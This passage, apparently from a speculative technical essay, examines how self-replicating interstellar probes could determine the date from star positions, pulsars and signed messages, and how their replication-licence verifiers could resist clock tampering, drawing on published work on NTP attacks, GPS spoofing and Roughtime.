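4. calculates the angles it should see and compares them with the measured ones;
5. adjusts the guess and repeats.

The second step uses the equation

**s** = **r** + **v**(t + |**r**|/c − |**s**|/c) − **x**.

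Here **r** is the star's catalogue position, **v** is its velocity, t is the time since the catalogue date, **x** is the craft's position and **s** is the star's position as seen from the craft. The terms divided by c account for light's travel time. A probe arriving at Proxima sees the star as it is now, whereas an observer on Earth sees it as it was 4.2 years ago.

For the last step, Bailer-Jones used Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which 40 guesses move around at once and tend to settle where they best fit the angles. The middle value of the settled guesses is the answer, and their spread shows its uncertainty.

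He simulated 100 craft for each set of conditions. With ten stars, the typical errors were about 5 au in position, 5 kilometres per second in velocity and 0.2 years in the date. These results assumed that the craft measured angles to within one arcsecond and the stars' speeds towards or away from it to within 10 kilometres per second. Leaving out the speed measurements made little difference. With seven stars or fewer, the fit hardly improved on the starting guess.

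Measuring the angles more accurately improves all three results in proportion. If the angles were ten times as accurate, the date error would fall from about ten weeks to one. To get the same improvement in position from extra stars, the craft would need about 100 times as many. Extra stars helped the date even less, because the date error stopped shrinking after a few tens of stars.

The date is the hardest quantity to determine because it affects the angles only through the stars' movement. A star travelling at 50 kilometres per second covers about 10 au in a year, but the stars are hundreds of thousands of au away. When Bailer-Jones set the stars' velocities to zero, the fit could not find the date, though position and velocity came out as accurately as before. This mattered little for his purpose, navigation, because he needed the date only to place the stars. For a licence verifier,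 0.2 years is well within the one-year target.

The simulations don't show that a probe could recover from losing its clock, however. Each fit started within 10% of the true values, so the first guess at the date was never off by more than two years. Bailer-Jones also assumed that the craft had followed the stars since launch and could match each one to the catalogue. A probe restarting after 40 years without power would have to identify the stars again.

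### Beyond ten light-years and twenty years

The simulated craft were between 0.1 and 10 light-years from the Sun, and the simulated dates were 10 to 20 years after the catalogue's date. Of the three colonies in the running example, only Proxima lies within 10 light-years, and a probe that left when the makers compiled the catalogue would take 42 years to get there.

The catalogue's age alone adds little error to the date. Its errors in proper motion add up to about 2 milliarcseconds (thousandths of an arcsecond) per century, or 0.02 arcseconds after 1,000 years. The errors may be larger for some stars. *HD 38973 b* (2026) compared two releases of data from Gaia, the European satellite behind the best current catalogues, and found that the proper motions of bright stars typically differed by about 0.2 milliarcseconds a year. An error of that size for Barnard's star would shift the date by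 only a week after 1,000 years.

The probe must calculate each star's path in three dimensions. Barnard's star is approaching the Sun at 110 kilometres per second, so its motion across the sky will speed up as it gets closer. Seen from the Sun, it will move 3.07 degrees in the next 1,000 years, compared with 2.89 degrees at its present rate. If the probe's calculation used a constant rate, its date would be 65 years too late by then.

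Two stars that orbit each other don't move in straight lines, so Bailer-Jones advises modelling their orbits or leaving such stars out. Barnard's star is single. It has planets, but the one that González Hernández and colleagues confirmed has about a third of Earth's mass and pulls the star only about 24 kilometres to either side.

The probe's distance from the Sun causes a bigger problem. Bailer-Jones left catalogue errors out of his fit because they are usually much smaller than one arcsecond. That is true of the stars' directions from the Sun, but their distances are less certain. The distance to Barnard's star could be wrong by about 27 au. This hardly matters near the Sun, because the error lies along the line of sight, but from 4.2 light-years off to the side it would put the star about 7 arcseconds from its expected place. The star moves 23 au a year along the line between it and the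 Sun, so the probe's date might be off by just over a year. The probe could measure the distances better on the way, while its clock still worked, because its journey gives a baseline more than 100,000 times as wide as the Earth's orbit.

At the colony 100 light-years away, Barnard's star would look about 280 times fainter than it does from Earth, too faint for the small instruments Bailer-Jones has in mind. He suggests using the stars nearest the craft, but the catalogue's distances to those stars would be much less accurate. Even if its parallax error were as small as that of Barnard's star, a star 100 light-years away would be misplaced by about 7,800 au, a distance that a star moving at 50 kilometres per second takes more than 700 years to cover. If it measured enough angles, the probe could treat each star's distance as another unknown, but Bailer-Jones didn't simulate that.

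The probe could instead make its own map after it arrives. Suppose a star ten light-years from the colony is moving sideways at 50 kilometres per second, and the probe measures its position twice, 50 years apart, each time to within one arcsecond. If the probe then lost power for 40 years, it could find the date from the star's new position to within about eight months. More measurements or more stars would improve this. But the probe's clock must work while it makes the map, so this doesn't help a probe that arrives without the date.

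### The New Horizons photographs

Lauer and colleagues tested part of this with New Horizons, the NASA spacecraft that flew past Pluto in 2015. On 22 and 23 April 2020, when it was 47 au from the Sun, they used its camera to photograph Proxima and Wolf 359. Telescopes in Australia and Arizona photographed the same stars at nearly the same times. From New Horizons, Proxima appeared 32.4 arcseconds away from its position as seen from Earth, and Wolf 359 appeared 15.7 arcseconds away.

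The team found the spacecraft's position using only its photographs and the Gaia catalogue. They measured the directions of two stars against the faint stars behind them, which also removed nearly all the aberration, because aberration shifts neighbouring stars together. The spacecraft had to lie on a line through each star's catalogue position in the measured direction. The two lines should have crossed at the spacecraft, but measurement errors made them miss each other by 0.13 au. The team calculated the most likely point between them and expected it to be accurate to 0.44 au. Radio tracking from Earth showed that the estimate was 0.35 au from the true position.

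The team already knew the date and used it to move the stars from their 2016 catalogue positions to where they should have been in April 2020, but they could have found it from the photographs instead. Two stars give four measured numbers, and a craft that doesn't need to find its velocity has four unknowns, the three coordinates of its position and the date. With the team's catalogue values, an error of one year in the date would make the two lines of position miss each other by about 9 au. Measurement errors account for a gap of about half an au, so the date would have been accurate to within about three weeks. This calculation applies only close to the Sun, where errors in the stars' distances don't matter.

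Lauer and colleagues concluded that a craft leaving the Solar System should repeatedly photograph the best pair of nearby stars, Proxima and Barnard's star, instead of adding more distant ones. They expect this pair to remain the best within tens of thousands of au of the Sun, less than a light-year.

### Stars or pulsars

The table compares a date found from the motions of stars with one found from the gradual slowing of the Crab pulsar. The first row assumes a recent catalogue or table. For the pulsar, it also assumes that the probe knows its own speed to within 2 kilometres per second.

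| | Star positions | Crab pulsar's period |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the date | about 10 weeks with ten stars | about 6 days |
| Extra error when the table is 1,000 years old | about a week for Barnard's star | up to about 45 years |
| Effect of a position error of 1 au | up to 19 days for Barnard's star | up to 8 minutes |
| Instrument | star tracker or small camera | radio dish or X-ray telescope |

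The motions of stars give a better date than the Crab pulsar for a probe that has spent centuries near home, where its makers' star catalogue still works. The Crab is better for a probe that is far from home and has only a rough estimate of its position, provided it has a recent table of the pulsar's period. A probe that reaches the colony 100 light-years away with a dead clock and a 1,000-year-old table has neither advantage, and its date from the Crab may be wrong by decades.

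Navigating by stars also takes less equipment than navigating by pulsars. Commercial star trackers a few centimetres across already measure angles to about one arcsecond, and the opening of the camera on New Horizons is only 21 centimetres wide. Lauer and colleagues think pulsars are the better choice if a spacecraft can easily carry the instruments, but using a camera that is already on board for other reasons costs less.

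The date from the Crab's period and the date from the stars' motions have mostly different sources of error. A glitch in the Crab affects only the pulsar date, and an error in a star's distance has almost no effect on it. The probe also needs a steady oscillator to measure the Crab's period, but not to measure the angles between stars. An oscillator that ran wrong by one part in 10,000 would put the pulsar date out by about three months.

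However, the methods share some weaknesses. If a probe calculates its speed from the angles of stars, any error in those angles will cause a small error in the pulsar date. The probe may also store the star catalogue and the pulsar table in the same memory, where one intruder could alter both.

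## Attacks on the probe's clock and the defences

Drift, power cuts and old tables can give a probe the wrong date by accident. A thief may also want the date to be wrong, and can choose whether it is too early or too late.

### Who gains from a wrong date

Setting a probe's clock back makes it accept expired licences, certificates and epoch keys. Suppose a thief holds the key for epoch 11, which ended in 3100, and the year is now 3130. The probe refuses everything the thief signs unless somebody sets its clock back by at least 30 years. A thief whose key has not yet expired can gain just as much by stopping the clock, because the key then never expires.

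Setting the clock forward makes valid licences look expired, so legitimate copying stops. It also opens later epochs early. A thief who took the key for epoch 12 from its vault would normally have to wait until 3100 to use it, and the origin might cancel the key before then. Setting the clock forward lets the thief use the key at once. It doesn't make the key last longer, because the clock keeps running and leaves epoch 12 a century after entering it.

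| Attacker | Gain from setting the clock back | Gain from setting it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who sends false signals and has no key | can deliver old licences that nobody used | stops honest copying |
| Thief with an expired key | can use the key again | stops honest copying |
| Thief with the key for a later epoch | none | can use the key early |
| Intruder with access to one parent probe | all its offspring accept old licences | all its offspring stop copying |

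An attacker who can rebuild a probe can remove the verifier, so they don't need to touch the clock. The last row covers an intruder with less control, such as one who gets in through a maintenance port or a fault in the radio software. Each parent probe sets its offspring's clocks, so tampering with one clock can spread the error to all of that probe's descendants.

### Attacks on clocks on Earth

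Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which gets the time from internet servers. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker on the network path between a computer and its time server could move the computer's clock by hours or even years, because hardly anyone uses NTP's optional authentication. The best time to attack is just after the time program starts.

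An attacker has to move the clock by minutes to reuse a Kerberos login ticket, by months to defeat signed internet address records (which last about 30 days), and by years to revive a website's certificate. An attack on a 50-year licence would usually need a shift of decades, which is easier to notice.

One of the attacks targets computers that check a network's routing records. Such a computer keeps a numbered list of the records and rejects any list with a lower number. The attacker sets the clock forward, so that the computer discards its list and the number with it, then sets the clock back, so that the computer accepts an old list. A probe that discarded revocation notices once the revoked certificates had expired would have the same weakness. It should keep every notice, since each takes up only about 33 bytes.

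Time servers can also fail without an attacker. On 19 November 2012 the clocks on two important servers run by the US Navy went back about 12 years, which disabled login servers, telephone exchanges and routers.

Many time programs reject large clock jumps. SIDN's *Security flaws in Network Time Protocol make other (security) protocols vulnerable* warns that this does not stop an attacker who moves the clock in many small steps, and that devices without their own clock chip remain vulnerable when they start up. If a probe let an outside source correct its clock by up to a year every year, a false source could keep the date from ever advancing. The probe should therefore limit the total correction since it last confirmed the date in some other way.

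A computer that doesn't have even a rough date can't fetch the time over a secure connection. Chromium's *Sane Time* explains that a browser with a badly wrong clock can't check the server's certificate, so it can't make the connection.

Wrong clocks also cause many needless refusals. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) studied 361 million reports of certificate errors that Chrome users sent to Google over a year. A wrong clock on the user's computer caused 33.5% of the errors on Windows. In 6.7% of all reports the clock was more than a day behind, compared with 0.05% where it was more than a day ahead. These computers had all run into an error, so they are not a fair sample of clocks in general. The team didn't know why so many were slow, but suggested worn-out batteries, malicious software, and users setting their clocks back to get round software licences,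 which is also how an attacker could get round a replication licence.

The study also found a case that resembles a parent probe setting its copy's clock. When a user installed the antivirus program Avast, it created its own certificate, dated by the computer's clock. If the clock was wrong then and the user later corrected it, Avast went on using an expired certificate, and the user saw a warning on every secure site. The team estimated 1.5 million such warnings a week. An offspring probe that dated its records by its parent's wrong clock could have similar trouble after correcting the date.

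### Aircraft sent into the future

Aircraft get both the time and their position from GPS, and false GPS signals have become common. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024) counted 41,000 affected flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024.

Ken Munro, founder of the British security firm Pen Test Partners, told Reuters about an airliner whose clocks suddenly jumped forward by years. The aircraft lost its encrypted communications, and the airline grounded it for weeks while engineers reset its systems by hand, according to The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024).

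Pen Test Partners' *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) describes what may be the same case and explains why the repair took so long. Many GPS receivers let the date move forwards but not backwards. Once a false signal had moved the date into the future, the true signal couldn't correct it, and engineers had to rewrite the memory of several systems. The article describes the aircraft's certificates as not yet valid, although a clock set forward would make them look expired.

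Some attackers also jam a receiver before sending it a false signal, according to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The jamming makes the receiver lose its record of recent positions and times, so it has nothing to compare with the false signal and can't detect a jump to a false date. A probe that has just restarted also lacks this record, as does a newly built copy.

### Faking the sky or changing the catalogue

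A GPS satellite broadcasts the date, so a single false transmitter can give a receiver the wrong one. A probe that uses pulsars and stars has to work out the date by comparing its measurements with a stored catalogue, and an attacker can interfere with either the measurements or the catalogue.

Faking the stars from outside the probe would be very hard. To set back the clock of a probe near the Sun by 50 years, an attacker would have to hide the real stars and make Barnard's star appear shifted by 520 arcseconds, Wolf 359 by 235 and Proxima by 195, each in a different direction. A false star a million kilometres away would have to stay within about five kilometres of the correct line of sight to appear in the right place to within an arcsecond, and that line would move as the probe orbited its own star.

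Radio pulsars are easier to fake. A dish 21 metres across, the size Becker and colleagues calculated for a typical millisecond pulsar, has a beam about 0.7 degrees wide at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. A transmitter a million kilometres away could be anywhere in a patch 12,000 kilometres across. To set the probe's clock back 50 years, an attacker would have to send pulses with a period about 2% too short for the Crab and 0.2% too short for Vela. The attacker would need a second transmitter for Vela, since it lies in another part of the sky. A cooperating probe 12,000 kilometres to one side could detect the fake by pointing its own dish at the Crab, because the false transmitter would be outside that dish's main beam.

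Changing the catalogue takes much less effort. Each method based on the sky measures the time since the catalogue's date and adds it to that date. If an intruder changes the stored date from 3000 to 2950, the pulsars and the stars both give a date 50 years too early but still agree with each other. A radioactive sample has the same weakness if the probe keeps the sample's purification date in the same memory.

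Computers that set their clocks over the internet have faced a similar problem. *Preventing (Network) Time Travel with Chronos* (Deutsch, Rozen Schiff and colleagues, 2018) describes a time program that compares many servers, so that a few bad ones cannot mislead it. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner, 2020) describes an attack that gets round this defence by targeting DNS, the internet's address directory, to send the program to servers that the attacker controls.

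The origin should sign the whole catalogue, including its date, and the verifier should check the signature every time it uses an entry. A thief with the origin's key could sign a false catalogue, so the probe should never replace the one it had at launch.

But catalogues go out of date. Deng and colleagues warn that astronomers must keep observing the pulsars during a mission, because long-range predictions of their pulses develop serious errors. A probe can make its own newer table, but the origin won't have signed it, so the probe can only check that the new table agrees with the signed one to within the older table's likely error. For a Crab table 1,000 years old, that error may be 45 years, so an intruder could hide a shift of that size in the update.

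An intruder might also replace the camera's readings before they reach the verifier, or write a new date directly into the clock's memory. The makers can put the clock, the catalogue and the verifier in one sealed unit and give each sensor a key for signing its readings. The intruder would then have to break into the sealed unit or into several sensors.

### A date that never moves backwards

The simplest defence against a clock being set back is for the verifier to store a floor, the earliest date that today could be, and never lower it. The verifier raises the floor as time passes and treats any source that gives an earlier date as wrong.

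The floor must be the earliest possible date rather than the best estimate. If the probe measured the date from the stars 1,000 times, with an independent error of about 0.2 years each time, and kept the latest result, chance alone would put the stored date about eight months ahead of the true date.

The makers can build the floor from memory cells that change only once. At one cell per year, 10,000 cells last 10,000 years. An intruder who controls the software could use up cells too soon but could not restore them. A parent would have to give each offspring a floor with as many used cells as its own.

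A floor does not detect a stopped clock, because the clock never goes backwards. The floor also makes forward errors permanent, as the aircraft engineers found. If something pushed a probe's floor 300 years into the future, the probe would refuse genuine licences for 300 years.

Earth could shorten the stoppage by sending that probe a licence dated by the probe's wrong clock. For the colony 100 light-years away, the fault report and the licence would take a total of 200 years to travel. The licence would have to name the probe, because otherwise other probes could use it 300 years later. Earth would also have to sign it with the key for a later epoch, before it would normally take that key out of storage.

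### What a signed message shows about the date

A probe can also raise its floor with messages from home. Suppose a message 100 light-years from Earth carries a genuine signature and the signing date 3003. Nothing travels faster than light, so the message can't have arrived before 3103. In general, an authentic message that its signer dated t, at a place d light-years away, shows that

today's date ≥ t + d.

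This holds even if the message took a longer route or somebody recorded it and replayed it years later, since either would only make today's date later. If the probe's distance from Earth is uncertain, it should use the smallest possible value of d.

The signer must never write a future signing date, and the verifier must not confuse the signing date with the licence's start date. A licence that a probe carries for use in year 1000 may have left Earth in year 0, so it proves only that year 0 has passed.

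If bulletins were sent yearly, a clock could be set back only as far as the time the last bulletin got through, so a thief who needed a 30-year shift would have to block every bulletin for 30 years. A parent can pass its latest bulletin to its offspring, which check the signature themselves. A parent that has a wrong clock, or that an intruder has altered, can withhold the bulletin but can't forge it.

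A thief with the key that signs bulletins could put any date on one. An early date has no effect because the probe's time floor never moves back, so a stolen bulletin key can't revive anything that has expired. A late date moves the floor forward, which stops honest copying and may open an epoch whose key the thief also holds.

The internet's newest answer to false time servers suggests a way to limit the push. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, describe a protocol for devices that have no idea of the date. The IESG, the group that approves internet standards, has approved it as an experimental one. Roughtime works as follows:

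1. The device sends a server a long random number.
2. The server signs a reply that includes this number, the time and a margin of error.
3. The device checks that the server's temporary key was allowed to sign at the time given in the reply.
4. It repeats this with at least two other servers, run by different organisations, and makes each new random number partly from the previous reply.

The chaining proves the order of the replies. If the earliest time one server allows is later than the latest time allowed by a server queried after it, at least one of them is wrong, and the device can send others signed proof of the conflict.

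The third step needs no clock, because the device compares the reply's date with the key's permitted dates. Ladd and Dansarie point out that a thief with a temporary key can sign false times even after the key has expired, but only times within its permitted dates. An origin could restrict each bulletin key in the same way. If a key could sign only dates from 3000 to 3100, a thief with that key could not push the floor at the colony 100 light-years away beyond 3200.

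Random numbers would also give the probe a latest possible date, which a bulletin can't. Suppose the probe sends Earth a random number and gets a signed reply, dated t, y years later. Earth couldn't have received the question until at least d years after the probe sent it, so the probe sent it no later than t − d. Today's date therefore lies

between t + d and t − d + y.

If a probe 100 light-years from Earth sends a query at time t and the reply arrives exactly 200 years later, Earth must have answered at t + 100. If a thief delays the reply by 30 years, the probe can only tell that Earth answered between t + 100 and t + 130. A reply that arrives in less than 200 years can't have come from Earth and must be a forgery.

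The probe has to keep an accurate count of the years while it waits, so a power cut would spoil the test. It could ask a trusted station five light-years away for the date and get an answer in ten years, provided the station's clock was accurate and its key uncompromised.

### Combining sources that may be false

A probe with several sources can work out the date even when one of them is false. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method for systems that control industrial processes, and NTP uses a refined version of it. Each source gives a range of values. If at most f of the n sources are false, the answer runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f of the ranges.

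Suppose the true date at the colony 100 light-years away is 3104, and an intruder has set the on-board clock back by 42 years. The probe has made its own star map since it arrived.

| Source | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| On-board clock | 3061 | 3063 |
| Crab pulsar's period | 3101 | 3106 |
| Star positions | 3102 | 3105 |
| Americium sample | 3099 | 3109 |

With four sources, one of which may be false, the date must lie in at least three of their ranges. The number of ranges containing a given year is one from 3061 to 3063, zero until 3099, one from 3099, two from 3101, and three from 3102 to 3105, after which it drops below three. The date is therefore between 3102 and 3105, and the false clock has had no effect. If the probe also holds a bulletin that Earth signed in 3003, its floor is 3103, and the range narrows to 3103 to 3105.

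A probe needs at least four sources to keep the answer precise when one is false. Each end of the answer lies in at least three of the four ranges, so at least two ranges contain both ends. At least one of those two is honest, and the answer can't be wider than that range. With only three sources, the false source's range might be the only one containing both ends. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 3f + 1 sources to withstand f false ones, so withstanding two takes seven.

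If two of the four sources are false, the error in the date is still limited, because three ranges have to agree and at least one of them would come from a true source. At worst, the date could move to the edge of the americium range, which is the widest. A probe should therefore leave out any source so imprecise that an error as large as its full range would be dangerous.

The vote treats the sources as independent, but an intruder may be able to alter several at once. In the example, changing one stored date could shift the pulsar, star and americium estimates back by 50 years. Their three ranges would then agree on 3052 to 3055, and the vote would reject the clock even if it was right. The floor at 3103 would expose the error. The probe therefore needs both the vote and the floor, and it should store the floor in separate memory from the catalogue.

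### Accepting a licence only if every possible date fits

The verifier should accept a licence only if the whole range of possible dates falls inside the licence's validity window. With a range of 3103 to 3105, a licence for 3100 to 3150 passes. If the range is 3149 to 3151, the probe refuses that licence because it might already have expired. As long as the true date lies in the range, the probe can't accept an expired licence.

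The rule shortens the usable window for honest probes at both ends. If a probe's date range is w years wide and the window lasts L years, the probe can use the licence for L − w years. A two-year range leaves 48 years of a 50-year licence. A probe that relied on a 1,000-year-old Crab table, with an error of up to 45 years either way, would have a range about 90 years wide and could never accept a 50-year licence. It would need a better date from another source before it could copy itself.

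Overlapping licences remove the gaps. If a new licence starts every P years, copying can continue without interruption as long as P is no more than L − w. With a new 50-year licence every five years, a probe could tolerate a range 45 years wide.

The boundary between epochs needs extra care because no licence is valid on both sides of it. Around the year 3100, a probe that knows the date only to within a two-year range couldn't tell whether epoch 11 had ended. It could hold an honest licence from each epoch, one valid until the boundary and the other from it, and accept them as a pair, since one of them is valid whichever date is right. A thief with only one epoch's key can't produce the pair.

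Once the probe has a good range for the date, it can use its clock to keep that range current. Ladd and Dansarie widen the range by the clock's largest possible rate error multiplied by the time elapsed. With a steady quartz clock, 100 years would add less than an hour at each end. If the clock stops, the probe still has its floor but the range has no upper end, so the verifier refuses every licence.

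### Stopping when the sources disagree

If too few sources agree, the probe has no trustworthy date and should not copy itself. An attacker can therefore stop honest probes without stealing a key. How easy this is depends on how many false sources the makers choose to tolerate.

| Sources | False sources tolerated | False sources needed to stop copying | False sources needed to set any date |
|---|---|---|---|
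| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Tolerating more false sources makes the probe harder to stop but easier to deceive. The last column does not account for the floor, which would still block a date set too far back.

When in doubt, the probe should stop. Stopping by mistake loses only time, but accepting a stolen key for decades too long can fill the probe's neighbourhood with copies that are hard to remove.

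An outside attacker doesn't gain much from this rule either. Anyone who can send a probe convincing false signals can probably also jam its licences, which would stop it when its last licence expires. Faked signals would stop it sooner but would also reveal that somebody nearby was interfering.

An attack should stop the probe from copying only while the attack lasts. A jammer has to keep transmitting, but a single false date that raised the floor by 1,000 years would stop copying for 1,000 years. When sources disagree, the probe should therefore pause copying without changing its floor. It should raise the floor by more than its clock's normal progress only if the vote supports the new date or at least two independent authorities have signed it.

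Such a message could still do harm. Thieves who controlled two authorities could broadcast a false date to every probe in range, while someone with a transmitter at one star can affect only the probes there. The remaining protection is a limit on how far any bulletin can raise the floor, like the permitted dates in Roughtime.

As with the length of a licence, the right balance depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. A factory that takes 500 years to build one probe can keep working when it knows the date only roughly, which avoids many needless stops, as long as it checks its licence again before launch. Machines that copy themselves in five years need the strict rule.
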